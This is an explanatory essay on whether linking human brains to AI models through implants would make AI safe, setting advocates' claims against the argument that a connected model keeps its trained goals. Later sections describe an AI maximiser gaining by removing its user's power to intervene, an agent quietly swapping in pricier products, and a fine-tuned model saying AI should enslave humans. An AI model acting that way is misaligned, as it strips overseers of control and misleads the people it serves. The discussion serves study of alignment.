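# Merging with AI and the need for aligned AI goals

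## Brain-computer interfaces, AI models and what "merging" means

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both. Researchers test implanted BCIs mainly in people with paralysis or loss of speech, who use them to move a cursor, type or talk. Some technologists want to use the same hardware to merge people with artificial intelligence (AI). *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (Long, 2021) quotes Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, each calling a merger with AI the best outcome he can see.

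Merging means coupling a person and an AI system so closely that the two act or feel like one agent. Advocates propose it as protection against a powerful AI whose goals conflict with people's. Critics reply that the AI would still have whatever goals its training gave it. The disagreement depends on details of both the implant and the model.

### From electrode to action

On 29 October 2026 Neuralink announced a prototype that connects a person's brain to an AI model. A participant in its speech study thinks of saying "Hey Neuralink" together with a task, and the system starts an agent built on Grok, the AI model of another of Elon Musk's companies, according to NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026). An agent is an AI model that can operate software as well as produce text. The person, the interface and the AI model at the computer end together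 form a joint system, and the AI model is its connected model.

Neuralink's surgical robot sews very fine threads, each carrying electrodes, into the surface of the brain. Vance recounts in *The Merge* that the threads in the company's first patient went into the motor cortex, the region that directs movement. When the person tries to move or speak, neurons there fire to signal the muscles. The electrodes pick up the small electrical changes this produces, even if injury or disease has cut the route to the muscles.

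A program called the decoder then turns the recordings into commands, letters or words. Engineers usually train it by asking the person to attempt preset movements or sentences and adjusting the program until its output matches them. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes an implant whose users try to move their fingers while an AI model predicts which keyboard letter each attempt corresponds to. Engineers can also reuse part of a decoder trained on another person. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink, which has collected more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, moved a decoder from one participant to another and left 99% of its weights (the adjustable numbers in a trained model) unchanged. It still did better than the decoder the second person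 had been using.

The decoder's output goes to the connected model as an instruction, and the model then works for a while without input from the brain. If the person asks in half a dozen words to reorder last week's groceries, the model opens the shop's site, finds the old order, picks a substitute for whatever has sold out, and accepts or declines the delivery charge. None of those choices came through the electrodes. The person then sees or hears the result and can stop the model or correct it. With Neuralink's present implants, this feedback arrives through the eyes and ears, as it would for anyone at a keyboard.

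Cursor control involves fewer steps. The decoder turns brain activity into cursor movement, and the person steers throughout, with no connected model making choices in between. When the cursor goes the wrong way, the decoder has misread the person. Connecting an agent to the decoder adds another kind of failure, because the agent can do something the person would not have wanted even when the decoder gets every word right.

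### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Every step in that chain reads from the brain. Sensors outside the head can record brain activity without surgery, but scalp, fat and skull lie in the way, and Long notes that only electrodes inside the skull can currently pick out individual neurons.

Writing means stimulating the brain so that the person perceives, feels or does something different. Doctors already use it to treat some disorders, with closed-loop devices that record brain activity and adjust their stimulation in response. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay from MIT's college of computing, counts systems that read and write among the most transformative uses of AI in the coming decade, but it argues only for clinically supervised devices, not for consumer gadgets or enhancement. Neuralink's writing device, Blindsight, would convert camera images into electrical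 pulses delivered to the visual cortex. As of November 2026 no person had received it, and the company had published results only from monkeys, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* (2026).

The difference matters for merging because a connected model that could write to the brain would deliver its output without going through a screen or the senses. It might affect how the person felt about a result as well as the result itself. Long assumes that a merger would require both reading and writing, and he expects it to need breakthroughs in implantation techniques and materials.

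### How a model comes by its behaviour

Engineers train a model like Grok rather than writing its behaviour as a list of rules. They start with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make its predictions slightly better. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, helpful or vile, and has no consistent manner.

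In post-training, developers train a model on examples of good answers, then have it produce its own answers and score them. The scores, or rewards, may come from human raters, from another model that imitates those raters, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers choose what to reward rather than installing a goal directly, and the model ends up with whatever tendencies earned the reward.

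The company that deploys the model can shape it further without any training. It usually places a system prompt before the user's input, with standing instructions on tone, tools and forbidden topics. The company can rewrite this prompt in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. Updates can change the model more deeply, since the developer retrains or replaces it, and a product with the same name may then behave differently. Decoders change too. A few weeks after surgery, some of the threads in Neuralink's first patient pulled out of his brain, and Clubic reports that the engineers had to alter their algorithms to restore his control of the cursor.

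A model's training objective is easy to confuse with its learned goals. The *training objective* is the score that training adjusts the model to improve. A call centre sets a similar objective when it pays staff by the number of calls they close each hour. *Learned goals* are what the trained model tends to bring about, which may be something else. A clerk there may learn to hang up on anyone with a complicated problem, and may keep doing so in a later job where nobody counts the calls.

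*Alignment* is the match between an AI system's learned goals and what the people it serves want. A babysitter who wants the children safe, whether or not anyone is checking, is aligned with the parents. *Intent* is what a person wants done in a given case, as distinct from the person's values in general. If someone on a diet orders cake, a waiter who brings it serves their intent but not their wish to lose weight, which belongs to their values.

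An AI model has already gone through pretraining and post-training before it is connected to a brain implant. Its weights normally stay fixed while someone uses it, so it receives signals from the implant as input, much as it receives typed words. The signals change the model itself only if someone trains it on them.

### Enhancement, merging and alignment aid

Long sorts the ways BCIs might matter to AI safety into three categories, and credits them to an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. AI safety is the field that works on keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm.

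*Enhancement* would raise human abilities, through new senses or better thinking, and would help with alignment only indirectly, by making the people who work on it smarter. For example, the *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists the idea of AI researchers communicating brain to brain to share concepts along with their context. *Merge* covers the proposals of Musk and Altman. *Alignment aid* would use brain recordings as training data, on the theory that a model could learn more about what people think and approve of from their neural activity than from their words alone. Long thinks alignment aid only requires reading brain activity, and that existing devices outside the skull might be good enough.

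The hope discussed here, that joining people to AI would make AI safe, belongs to the merge category. It overlaps with alignment aid in one case. Advocates of merging may answer critics by saying that a model joined to a brain would keep learning from it, which would mean the joint system was using the person's signals to train its AI half.

"Merge" is also the vaguest of Long's terms. He found it unclear what the proposals meant, and he reported that the idea was unpopular among AI safety researchers as a route to alignment. A forum reply to the question *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* also calls merging with AI "under-defined". Altman's account, which Long quotes, ranges from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Vance says the Merge is Silicon Valley's name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become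 one, and he writes of AI fused into the brain of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient. But the implant Arbaugh received in January 2024 was for moving a cursor.

One problem with the word "merging" is that it combines two claims: that the person no longer notices a boundary between self and machine, and that the two have the same goals. The feeling of unity seems to come easily. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) relays Neuralink's account that new users of the company's cursor implant begin by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. This is not evidence of shared goals, because a cursor has no goals. A person connected to an AI model could feel united with it even if their goals differed, and only shared goals would answer a worry about what AI pursues.

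### What implants do at the end of 2026

Neuralink's trials offer the most publicised figures, nearly all of them from the company. It counted 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 on 25 November, when it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to launch a trial named LINK. This is a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the study but not the implant, and that Neuralink's announcement did not give the number of participants or the length of the trial. Growth has been slower than Musk forecast in July 2024, when, according to Clubic, he spoke of about a thousand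 recipients by 2026.

The usual measure of cursor control is bandwidth, the rate at which information crosses the interface, in bits per second. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so 8 bits per second is enough to pick one option out of 256 every second. According to Neuralink figures collected by Tesla Mag, an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants with implants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Others typed at up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to imagined finger movements. These are good results for people who cannot use their hands.

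Speech implants have progressed faster. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that one participant, in the first week of use, produced 75 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, with 5.8% of the words wrong. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, cautions that the company had not published a peer-reviewed paper or described the test tasks, and that nothing was yet known about long-term performance. The better evidence on durability comes from the University of California, Davis, though it also involves only one person. According to Constantin's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026), researchers there reported in *Nature Medicine* that a man with ALS had used a speech implant independently every day for two years at 99% accuracy.

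No existing device merges anyone with a general AI system, one that can take on most kinds of task. The cursor and speech implants use decoders, each trained for a narrow job. The Grok prototype comes nearest, but its user dictates instructions to an agent, much as other people do by voice or keyboard. According to Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), Neuralink tried it with a single participant and has released no detailed data on its speed, accuracy or reliability. Nothing in the public descriptions suggests that the implant changed Grok's weights, or that the participant had any say in the rewards that shaped them.

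Engineers may well build brain-computer connections that are faster and run both ways. If someone connects a human brain to a far more capable model, does anyone still have to give the model the right goals?

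## The case that human intent would steer the joint system

Advocates of merging mostly answer that the person would supply the goals, while the connected model would add speed and knowledge. Elon Musk has made this case for years. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports his view that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, because digital intelligence will far surpass biological intelligence.

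He and others offer four reasons to expect that a merged AI would stay on people's side: it would be part of the person; it would serve the person, much as one part of the brain already serves another; it would understand people better, because they could tell it more; and it would have no reason to fight them. Speakers tend to treat these as one argument, but each assumes something different about the model's learned goals.

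### Identity: a third layer of the self

Musk describes the mind as already having layers. The limbic system, deep in the brain, supplies hunger, fear and desire. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, thinks and plans. Phones and computers are what he calls the tertiary layer, and he says everyone is already a cyborg because people rely on them all day. An implant would move this layer inside the head and add an AI model to it.

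Tim Urban developed the idea at length in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* in 2017, after interviewing Musk. Musk told him that such a layer could conceivably feel like part of its user: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." Urban compares this to hunger, which starts in the limbic system, yet a hungry person says "I'm hungry" rather than attributing the feeling to something else. He expects that if the AI found the answer to a problem at work, the person would likewise feel that they had found it themselves.

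The argument allows for conflict between the layers. Urban expects a dispute with the AI layer to feel like a person arguing with themselves, as when someone means to do their tax return but also wants to watch television. He makes a similar point about knowledge, ranking the ways someone might get facts from the internet through an implant. At one of the higher levels, a fact arrives the moment the person wants it, and they can't tell whether it came from the network or from their own memory. At the highest, they could take in *Moby Dick* and have opinions about its themes as if they had read it. Ramez Naam, a technology writer whom Urban interviewed, thought all of this possible eventually, though he expected the *Moby Dick* level to take a very long time, if it came at all.

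Urban writes that he understood the idea one night while rereading Musk's quotes, but the next day, trying to explain it to a friend, he was again picturing an AI that talked with him. He kept going back and forth, and ended up somewhere between believing Musk and taking his word for it. Nobody had such a device to try, so neither Musk's confidence nor Urban's doubt is much evidence of how it would feel.

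Ray Kurzweil, the AI pioneer known for predicting a "singularity" in which technology carries people past their present limits, puts the idea in more familiar terms. In September 2026 he joined Subsense, a start-up that wants to build a brain-computer interface from nanoparticles that the user snorts. At the announcement he said the eventual aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026). The phone is a good example for this side because many people already treat theirs as part of themselves and feel its loss that way.

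The limbic system and the cortex developed together in one body that neither can leave, so it is easy to suppose that they work towards the same life even when they briefly conflict. A connected model's goals come from elsewhere, so applying the identity argument to safety depends on the further assumption that these goals become the person's own, or at least stop mattering, once the two feel like one.

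Musk proposes that the speed of the link would bring this about. In the Wait But Why interviews, he asked how anyone could ensure that separate and vastly smarter AIs did not have "optimization functions" opposed to humanity's interests. His answer was that an AI is more likely to turn on people the more "other" it is, and that with a tight enough symbiosis it would no longer be other.

### Service: the cleverer part works for the simpler one

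The service argument starts from the same layers but doesn't depend on how anything feels. Musk made it in an August 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, whose transcript is titled *Elon Musk*. When Fridman asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species, one far cleverer than they are, Musk suggested that humans might be a "source of will".

Musk gives sex as an example. He says the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, yet it spends an enormous amount of thought on satisfying a limbic desire, mostly with no intention of producing children. Dating apps then use data centres to serve the same desire. Musk suggests that a far more capable AI could likewise be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy".

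Musk's argument has some force against a common worry about advanced AI, that something much more intelligent than people would have no reason to do what they want. He can reply that the human brain is a counterexample. The cortex could outwit the limbic system, yet it spends most of the day arranging the food, comfort and company that the limbic system wants. If AI related to people in the same way, they could benefit from it without matching its intelligence, as long as they continued to want things.

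Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on anatomy. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, written in 2024, he imagines everyone with a personal AI assistant, then with the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a thousand-person one. Each person becomes something like the chief executive of a vast and tireless organisation. The number and quality of their goals, along with old advantages such as charm and connections, replace technical skill as the limit on what they can do. Ball states his premise: "Our AI systems will work for us". He expects the systems to interact in ways that people may not be able to follow, but he says the real difficulty is how humanity will cope with so much change, not whether AI itself will seek to do harm. He welcomes the merge mainly as a way for people to keep up.

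Fridman objected to Musk's version, saying that human will is more than appetite, since people also want power and some want to relieve suffering. Musk replied that the desire for power is limbic too, and that not everybody cares about suffering. The objection matters because serving a person's urges can mean failing their values. A model that only satisfied limbic urges would order cake for a dieter every time. People don't always act on those urges, as Musk acknowledged later in the conversation. He described how his engineers learn to delete parts they feel nervous about losing, and called this "a cortical override to a limbic instinct".

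He also acknowledged that people have higher goals, and said his own is to understand the universe. He hopes AI will share this goal, and says it is the mission of Grok and of xAI, the company he set up to build Grok. This fits a little awkwardly with the argument that will comes from the user, because here the developer supplies an aim.

Musk says that the AI might be trying to make people happy "in a benign scenario", so the service argument assumes a model that already aims to satisfy its user. The comparison with the brain gives a reason to think that such an arrangement could exist and last, however large the gap in intelligence, but no reason to think that connecting a model to a brain would produce one. For that, something in the connection would have to train the model, as a lifetime in the same body has presumably shaped the cortex.

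### Bandwidth: telling the model more

Musk told Fridman that many years ago he had asked himself what might keep AI from aligning with "collective human will", and that his answer was the slowness of human output. He compared people to a plant whose owner would like to make it happy but gets little information from it.

He estimates that a person's average output is below one bit per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, and he reckons that nobody produces that many tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and write, in a day. The estimate is rough because it counts each token as a single bit. A word usually carries several, so a talkative person may exceed that rate. The difference matters little for his comparison with machines that could exchange terabits, or trillions of bits, every second.

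He adds that speech loses information at both ends. A speaker has to model what the listener already knows, compress an idea into a few syllables, and hope that the listener reconstructs something close to the original. Musk thinks this compression may do some good, because it makes people work out what they mean. He would still take a faster channel, though he expects it would make people more long-winded, much as programmers became when computer memory got cheap.

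Ordering groceries through an agent illustrates what he hopes for. An order of half a dozen words leaves most of the choices to the agent. Over a link a thousand times faster, the shopper could in principle give a view on every choice, with reasons, and react while the agent was still working. Using an agent would become more like moving a cursor, with the person steering the whole way. The model would rely less on its own tendencies to fill gaps in the instructions, and the person would catch mistakes sooner.

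Musk thinks the rate of human output could rise by a factor of 1,000, and perhaps a million or more. He told Fridman that implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years, around 2029. Participants in Neuralink's trials have so far matched the speed of an ordinary computer mouse, around 10 bits per second. A megabit per second would be about 100,000 times faster.

Musk is careful not to overstate what this would achieve. When Fridman asked whether Neuralink was the best current approach to AI safety, Musk called it "an idea that may help" and said he would not claim it was a panacea or a sure thing. He had been just as guarded seven years earlier, when Urban pointed out that even a whole-brain interface would leave people thinking far more slowly than computers. Musk agreed that it would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". Critics sometimes argue as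 though he had promised more. He claims that people with a fast link to AI would be better placed than people without one, and showing that a fast link is not a guarantee does not refute that.

Another way to get more out of a slow channel is to have the AI do more of the interpreting. Musk touches on this when he says that a phone's biggest problem is figuring out what its user wants, which is why it has autocomplete. OpenAI plans to apply the idea to brain-computer interfaces. In January 2026 it announced an investment in Merge Labs, which is developing new kinds of these interfaces and counts Altman, in a personal capacity, among its founders. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the new interfaces will work better with an AI operating system that can "interpret intent", adapt to each user and cope with sparse or noisy signals.

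An operating system of this kind would sit between the decoder and everything the person does with the computer. When the signal was weak or ambiguous, it would use what it had learned about that person to choose the most likely meaning. The announcement presents this as useful. It opens by saying that technology becomes more powerful each time people gain a more direct way to express intent. It describes the interfaces as safe, but it does not argue that they would reduce the risk from advanced AI.

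Ball takes interpretation much further. He suggests that an AI with enough brain data "might be able to articulate a user's desires better than a user can". In his example, a writer has many half-noticed connections in mind for an essay, and the AI detects them all, turns them into a prompt, and has another model research and write the piece in seconds. He thinks this might also give AI systems access to tacit knowledge, which people use constantly but can't write down. He doesn't think it requires surgery, and he concentrates on devices worn outside the head, partly because of cost, regulation and medical risk. Scalp sensors pick up only a crude signal, but he points out that AI is good at finding meaning in crude signals. This makes his version closer to practical use than Musk's, although his 2024 examples, which involved guessing which object someone was picturing or decoding language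 in the brain, were still mostly laboratory work.

Both versions assume that an AI would fail to help people only because it didn't know what they wanted. In Musk's comparison, the plant's owner already wishes it well. If the owner wanted the windowsill for something else, a plant that could communicate more would not change the owner's mind. The bandwidth argument therefore works only if the model has learned the goal of doing what people tell it, or would tell it if they could.

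Ball's version also needs the model to be faithful to a person's desires where nobody can check. A person who gets the wrong groceries can see the mistake, but if the AI can identify their desires better than they can, they would have trouble telling when it gets those desires wrong.

### Common interest: one team

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, which shares its title with Vance's article, Altman argues that two species will come into conflict when both want something only one can have, in this case to be the dominant species on the planet. The argument doesn't require the AI to be malicious or faulty, because even reasonable goals conflict when they can't both be achieved.

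Altman would rather have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he guesses, humans will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of the evolutionary tree. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

Musk's version of the argument depends on many people merging with AI. Urban's essay distinguishes two dangers, that a few people might monopolise AI and that an AI might escape human control, and Musk hoped that merging would help with both. He pictured billions of "human-AI symbiotes" making decisions about the future together. He told Urban that a lone Superman with a bad character would be a disaster, but that a planet where everyone had the same powers could keep him in check. He also thought that if AI were tied to the wills of a large number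 of people, it would do what a large number of people wanted.

The plan depends on timing. Musk said he did not want superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface, and in 2017 he thought people without disabilities would be able to use such devices in eight to ten years. That period ends in 2027, and at the end of 2026 Neuralink was still enrolling people with paralysis and ALS in trials.

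The most developed recent version comes from D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI. His TED talk, *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (Phoenix, 2026), begins about two billion years ago, when photosynthesising bacteria filled the world with oxygen and caused a mass extinction. One cell took in another and kept it, and the absorbed cell became the mitochondrion, which powers every complex cell. Phoenix sees this as one of a series of major transitions in which separate things stop competing and start building a larger whole: molecules became cells, cells became bodies, and individuals became societies. He believes that humans and AI are next. He argues that an AI that stays separate will replace people, since it gets smarter, faster and cheaper every week. Phoenix summarises the lesson as a need to "eat the AI".

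The mitochondrion is a stronger precedent than a friendship or a company merger, because biology can explain why it works. Mitochondria can no longer live outside the cell, and they reach the next generation only when the cell divides, so whatever ruins the cell ruins them too. Phoenix acknowledges that such arrangements can fail and gives the example of cancer, in which a cell in effect stops acting as part of the body. For his comparison to hold, the connected model would have to depend on the person as the mitochondrion depends on the cell, so that it did well only when the person did.

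He also predicts that people will merge whether or not they find this persuasive. An article carried in the Center for Genetics and Society's news digest (2026) quotes him telling the audience that a colleague will get an implant first, and that they will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, but eventually give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". He may well be right, but this is a prediction about the job market, and people could rush to merge for competitive reasons without anyone having checked the AI's goals.

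Altman's version relies on the word "care". A team whose members look after one another is a good outcome, but the AI member would have to care about people too, and that would be one of its learned goals. In Altman's only example of a merge in progress, which he gives to show how far the merge has come, the algorithms do not look after him. He says that the merge has already begun, with phones directing what people do and social media feeds determining how they feel, and he describes getting badly addicted to the internet himself. He writes that the algorithms behind this "optimize for what their creators tell them to optimize for", in ways that no human could have worked out.

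### Musk in 2026

Musk has more recently doubted that humans will stay in control. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years. Asked whether humans would be in control in ten years, he said it was unlikely and compared people to chimpanzees, which nobody expects to be in charge of humans. He said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that it would be an exercise in vanity to think he could control an AI so much smarter than himself.

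He said people can try to make sure the AI "has good values", cares about humanity and wants people to be happy. He thinks the most important thing for safety is that the AI be curious and seek the truth. When the interviewer reminded him of an old remark that humans would at best end up as its pet Labradors, he answered that Labradors are pretty happy creatures. In 2017 he had offered Urban much the same consolation about humans becoming house cats.

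Elon Musk suggested that rival laboratories test one another's models for a week or two before release. He did not want the government to do the reviewing, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026).

None of this contradicts the service argument. The limbic system doesn't make the plans, and many of its drives are still satisfied. But an AI that runs things and is kind to people needs good values whether or not anyone has an implant, and its developers would have to train those values into it.

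## The case that a connected model keeps the goals it was trained with

Developers shape an AI model's behaviour before anyone connects it to a brain, and connecting it does not retrain it. If the model has learned goals that conflict with people's, an implant connects it more closely to a person without changing those goals. In what is called the relocation argument, critics conclude that merging moves the alignment problem into the joint system without solving it.

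### The argument in steps

1. A model's behaviour depends on its weights and on its input. The input includes the company's system prompt.
2. Training set the weights, and the model's learned goals came with them.
3. Connecting the model to a brain changes where its input comes from and where its output goes. The weights stay the same.
4. The model therefore has the same learned goals after the connection as before.

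Suppose developers rewarded a grocery-ordering agent partly for the value of the orders it completed, and it learned to replace sold-out items with more expensive brands. A customer would get the more expensive brand whether they typed the order or gave it through an implant, though with the implant they may not see the page where the swap happened. The same reasoning applies to good goals, so an agent that has learned to pick what the customer would have picked will keep doing so with an implant.

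A model can keep the same goals and still behave differently, because its behaviour depends on its input as well as its weights. A new kind of input can bring out behaviour that the developers never saw in testing. For example, a speech decoder that gets a few words in every hundred wrong will send the model instructions that no one would type. The developers would have to test the model again on decoded speech, even if they had already tested it on typed input.

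Some defenders of merging say that a model is only a tool with no goals of its own. This denies premise 2, since training would have left no goals for the model to keep. Others say that a model joined to a brain would go on learning from it, which denies premise 3, that the weights stay the same. The second reply is logically valid. If a company retrains the model on its user's brain signals, the goals may well change, and the outcome then depends on what that training rewards.

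A reader could also accept all four steps but dispute their importance. Following Urban's comparison with hunger, they could argue that if the AI layer feels like part of the person, its goals might as well count as the person's own. But this doesn't help the customer with the more expensive brand, who now also believes they wanted it and is less likely to notice the problem than someone who thinks of the agent as a company's product.

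A more practical defence is that the person would be in charge whatever the model tended to do, much as a driver can keep a car on the road when the steering pulls to the left. This may be true of the joint system even if the model keeps the goals it was trained with. It depends on whether the person can notice and overrule the model's bad choices, and so on how much the model does between checks.

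### From keeping up to having the right goals

The older objection to merging is about how much intelligence it could produce. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes five possible routes to superintelligence, including brain-computer interfaces. According to the reader's guide *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks this route is unlikely to succeed. His chapter concerns whether an implant could produce a superintelligence, but critics sometimes cite it as though it were about goals. The blogger niplav noted in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021) that Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, had used it to answer Musk's claim that Neuralink would help with alignment. If an implant did produce a superintelligence, Bostrom would be wrong, but nobody would yet know what goals the resulting hybrid would pursue.

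Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013), in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, came closer to the question of goals. They surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take on most kinds of task, including merging with it as a way for people to keep up. They report an objection from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that a hybrid of the two would barely differ from an AGI on its own. Kurzweil, who now backs a brain-interface start-up, argued similarly in 2001 that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace for only a couple of extra decades.

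The researcher Carl Shulman is less optimistic and, in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), estimates that human enhancements would let people keep up with AGI for only a few weeks or months. He expects AI research to rapidly improve the machine half of a human-AI cyborg while the brain stays much the same, until the cyborg is basically an AI system. He does allow that enhancement could help earlier if it led people to make better decisions about aligning the first AGI.

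These arguments about strength also bear on goals. If nearly all of a joint system's thinking happens in the model, the model's tendencies will determine most of what the system does. But the part that does most of the thinking is not necessarily in control. In Musk's example, the cortex does most of the thinking but still serves the limbic system. De Garis's objection is therefore incomplete without the relocation argument, because a stronger half will serve a weaker one only if it has learned to.

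Sotala and Yampolskiy thought engineers could in principle build an extension with the same basic architecture as the brain, which would integrate with it gradually, and that a person extended this way might keep their original values. They thought a program very unlike a brain might instead change how the brain worked, and that even smaller differences might lead people to adopt what the cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick called "cyborg values".

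Their distinction limits the relocation argument. A brain-like extension that started blank and grew up with its owner would bring no goals from earlier training, whereas a model like Grok is already trained when it is connected. Advocates who have the brain-like extension in mind and critics who have Grok in mind can both be right, though only the connected model exists even as a prototype.

### What niplav added

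niplav's essay is the fullest written version of the case against merging as a route to alignment, and also a modest one. Its author claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, and went looking for a proper explanation of how implants would make AI go well before writing one of the arguments down. Questions on two online forums produced no such explanation.

One complaint is that "merging" could mean several things, some of which niplav lists. A person could rate possible outcomes through an implant, and the ratings could form part of the AI's reward. A person could overwrite the actions an AI agent chooses. Or engineers could find the part of an AI system most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and have a person with an implant do it instead.

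Replacing the planner is the most interesting of these because it changes more than inputs and outputs. If a person did all the long-term planning, the model's own long-term goals would matter much less. But a large neural network has no obvious planning part that an engineer can remove, and the person would have to plan fast enough for the rest of the system. niplav expects this to become a problem once AI passes human ability at most of a task, because the person would then be the bottleneck and rivals with no human in the system could overtake the merged one. niplav thinks most other readings of merging amount to faster interaction between a person and a computer.

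niplav also argues that merging is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If an AI is already aligned, aligning it through an implant is trivial. If it is not, the implant does not align it. Shulman made much the same point in a comment that a reader quoted under the essay: creating aligned AGI through a brain interface requires an aligned AGI to link with, which makes the interface superfluous.

This argument is right about the two extremes but leaves out the cases in between. A model may mostly try to do what its user wants but fail because it misunderstands, or it may have good goals for everyday tasks and unreliable ones elsewhere. A better connection could make that model more useful and somewhat safer. Musk's guarded claim that Neuralink may help still holds in these cases, provided that someone has already done most of the alignment.

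niplav goes further in arguing that a misaligned AI would have a reason to remove the person's influence. The argument applies to a maximiser, a system that always takes whichever action scores highest by its goals. Suppose such a system scores its own plan at 10 and the plan its user would prefer at 6, and expects the user to step in 30% of the time. With the user able to interfere, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Without the user it is 10. The system gains by getting the user out of the way as long as doing so costs it less than 1.2 points. If the two scored the plans alike, the gain would be zero.

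The calculation assumes that the system is sure of its own scores. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows that a system which is trying to give its user what they want, but is unsure what that is, can have a reason to leave its off switch alone, because the user's decision to press it is evidence that the plan was bad. This answers niplav, but only if the system's goal is already to give the user what they want. Its developers would have to produce that goal, with or without an implant.

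The essay also answers Urban's hunger comparison by arguing that the limbic system is not an agent with its own plans that is smarter than the cortex. This objection doesn't apply to Musk's service argument, in which the human has the limbic role and the AI has the cortical role. But his argument raises the question of why the AI would want to serve.

A connected model could understand people's values without adopting them, though a common view is that it would serve people once it understood them. In 2023 someone asked on a forum whether brain interfaces could help with alignment, assuming that alignment is hard because AI models struggle to understand human values. In the thread, *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, niplav disagreed and described alignment as a matter of making a system's thinking "aimable at all". Sotala and Yampolskiy had earlier drawn a similar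 distinction, noting that people can come to understand someone else's values and still disagree with them. Understanding people can also make it easier to harm them, as when a fraudster uses knowledge of what lonely people want to deceive them.

### Whether a model has goals to keep

The tool reply is strongest against the claim that the AI will try to get rid of its user. A model like Grok starts work when someone gives it a task and stops when the task is done, and it is far from clear that it maximises anything across tasks. niplav assumes maximisers because the mathematics of other kinds of system was unsatisfactory, and accepts that merging might help with an AI that isn't a maximiser. Someone who thinks current models are not maximisers can therefore reject the arithmetic about removing the user.

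They would still have to account for the grocery agent, which can tend towards more expensive brands without any desire or ambition. A hammer has no such tendencies because it does nothing until someone swings it, and that person decides where every blow lands. A cursor decoder is nearly as passive. But a model becomes less like a tool as its user leaves more choices to it. When an agent receives half a dozen words and then makes twenty choices, its training largely determines how it makes them.

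A better version of the reply is that developers train models to follow instructions, so a connected model keeps a tendency to do what its user asks. This version is consistent with the relocation argument but is more optimistic about what gets relocated. Whether that optimism is justified depends on how reliably training produces the tendencies developers intend.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, thinks training is not at all a reliable way to give an AI the goals its developers intend. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking suggested that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do roughly what people want the vast majority of the time, Soares answered with an analogy from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Natural selection, in effect, trained humans on the single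 objective of passing on their genes, but humans came to like sex and sweet food, and then invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Soares expects AI training to go wrong in a similar way. He thinks that if powerful AIs did not care about people and used the world's resources for their own ends, people would tend to die as a side effect.

The analogy with natural selection illustrates how learned goals can differ from a training objective. It is weaker as a forecast because developers test models and retrain them to correct problems, and natural selection has no comparable step. Experiments on actual models are better evidence.

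### Goals that nobody chose

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or how an AI should treat people.

The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. A later version, which *Nature* published in January 2026, reports rates as high as 50% for some models.

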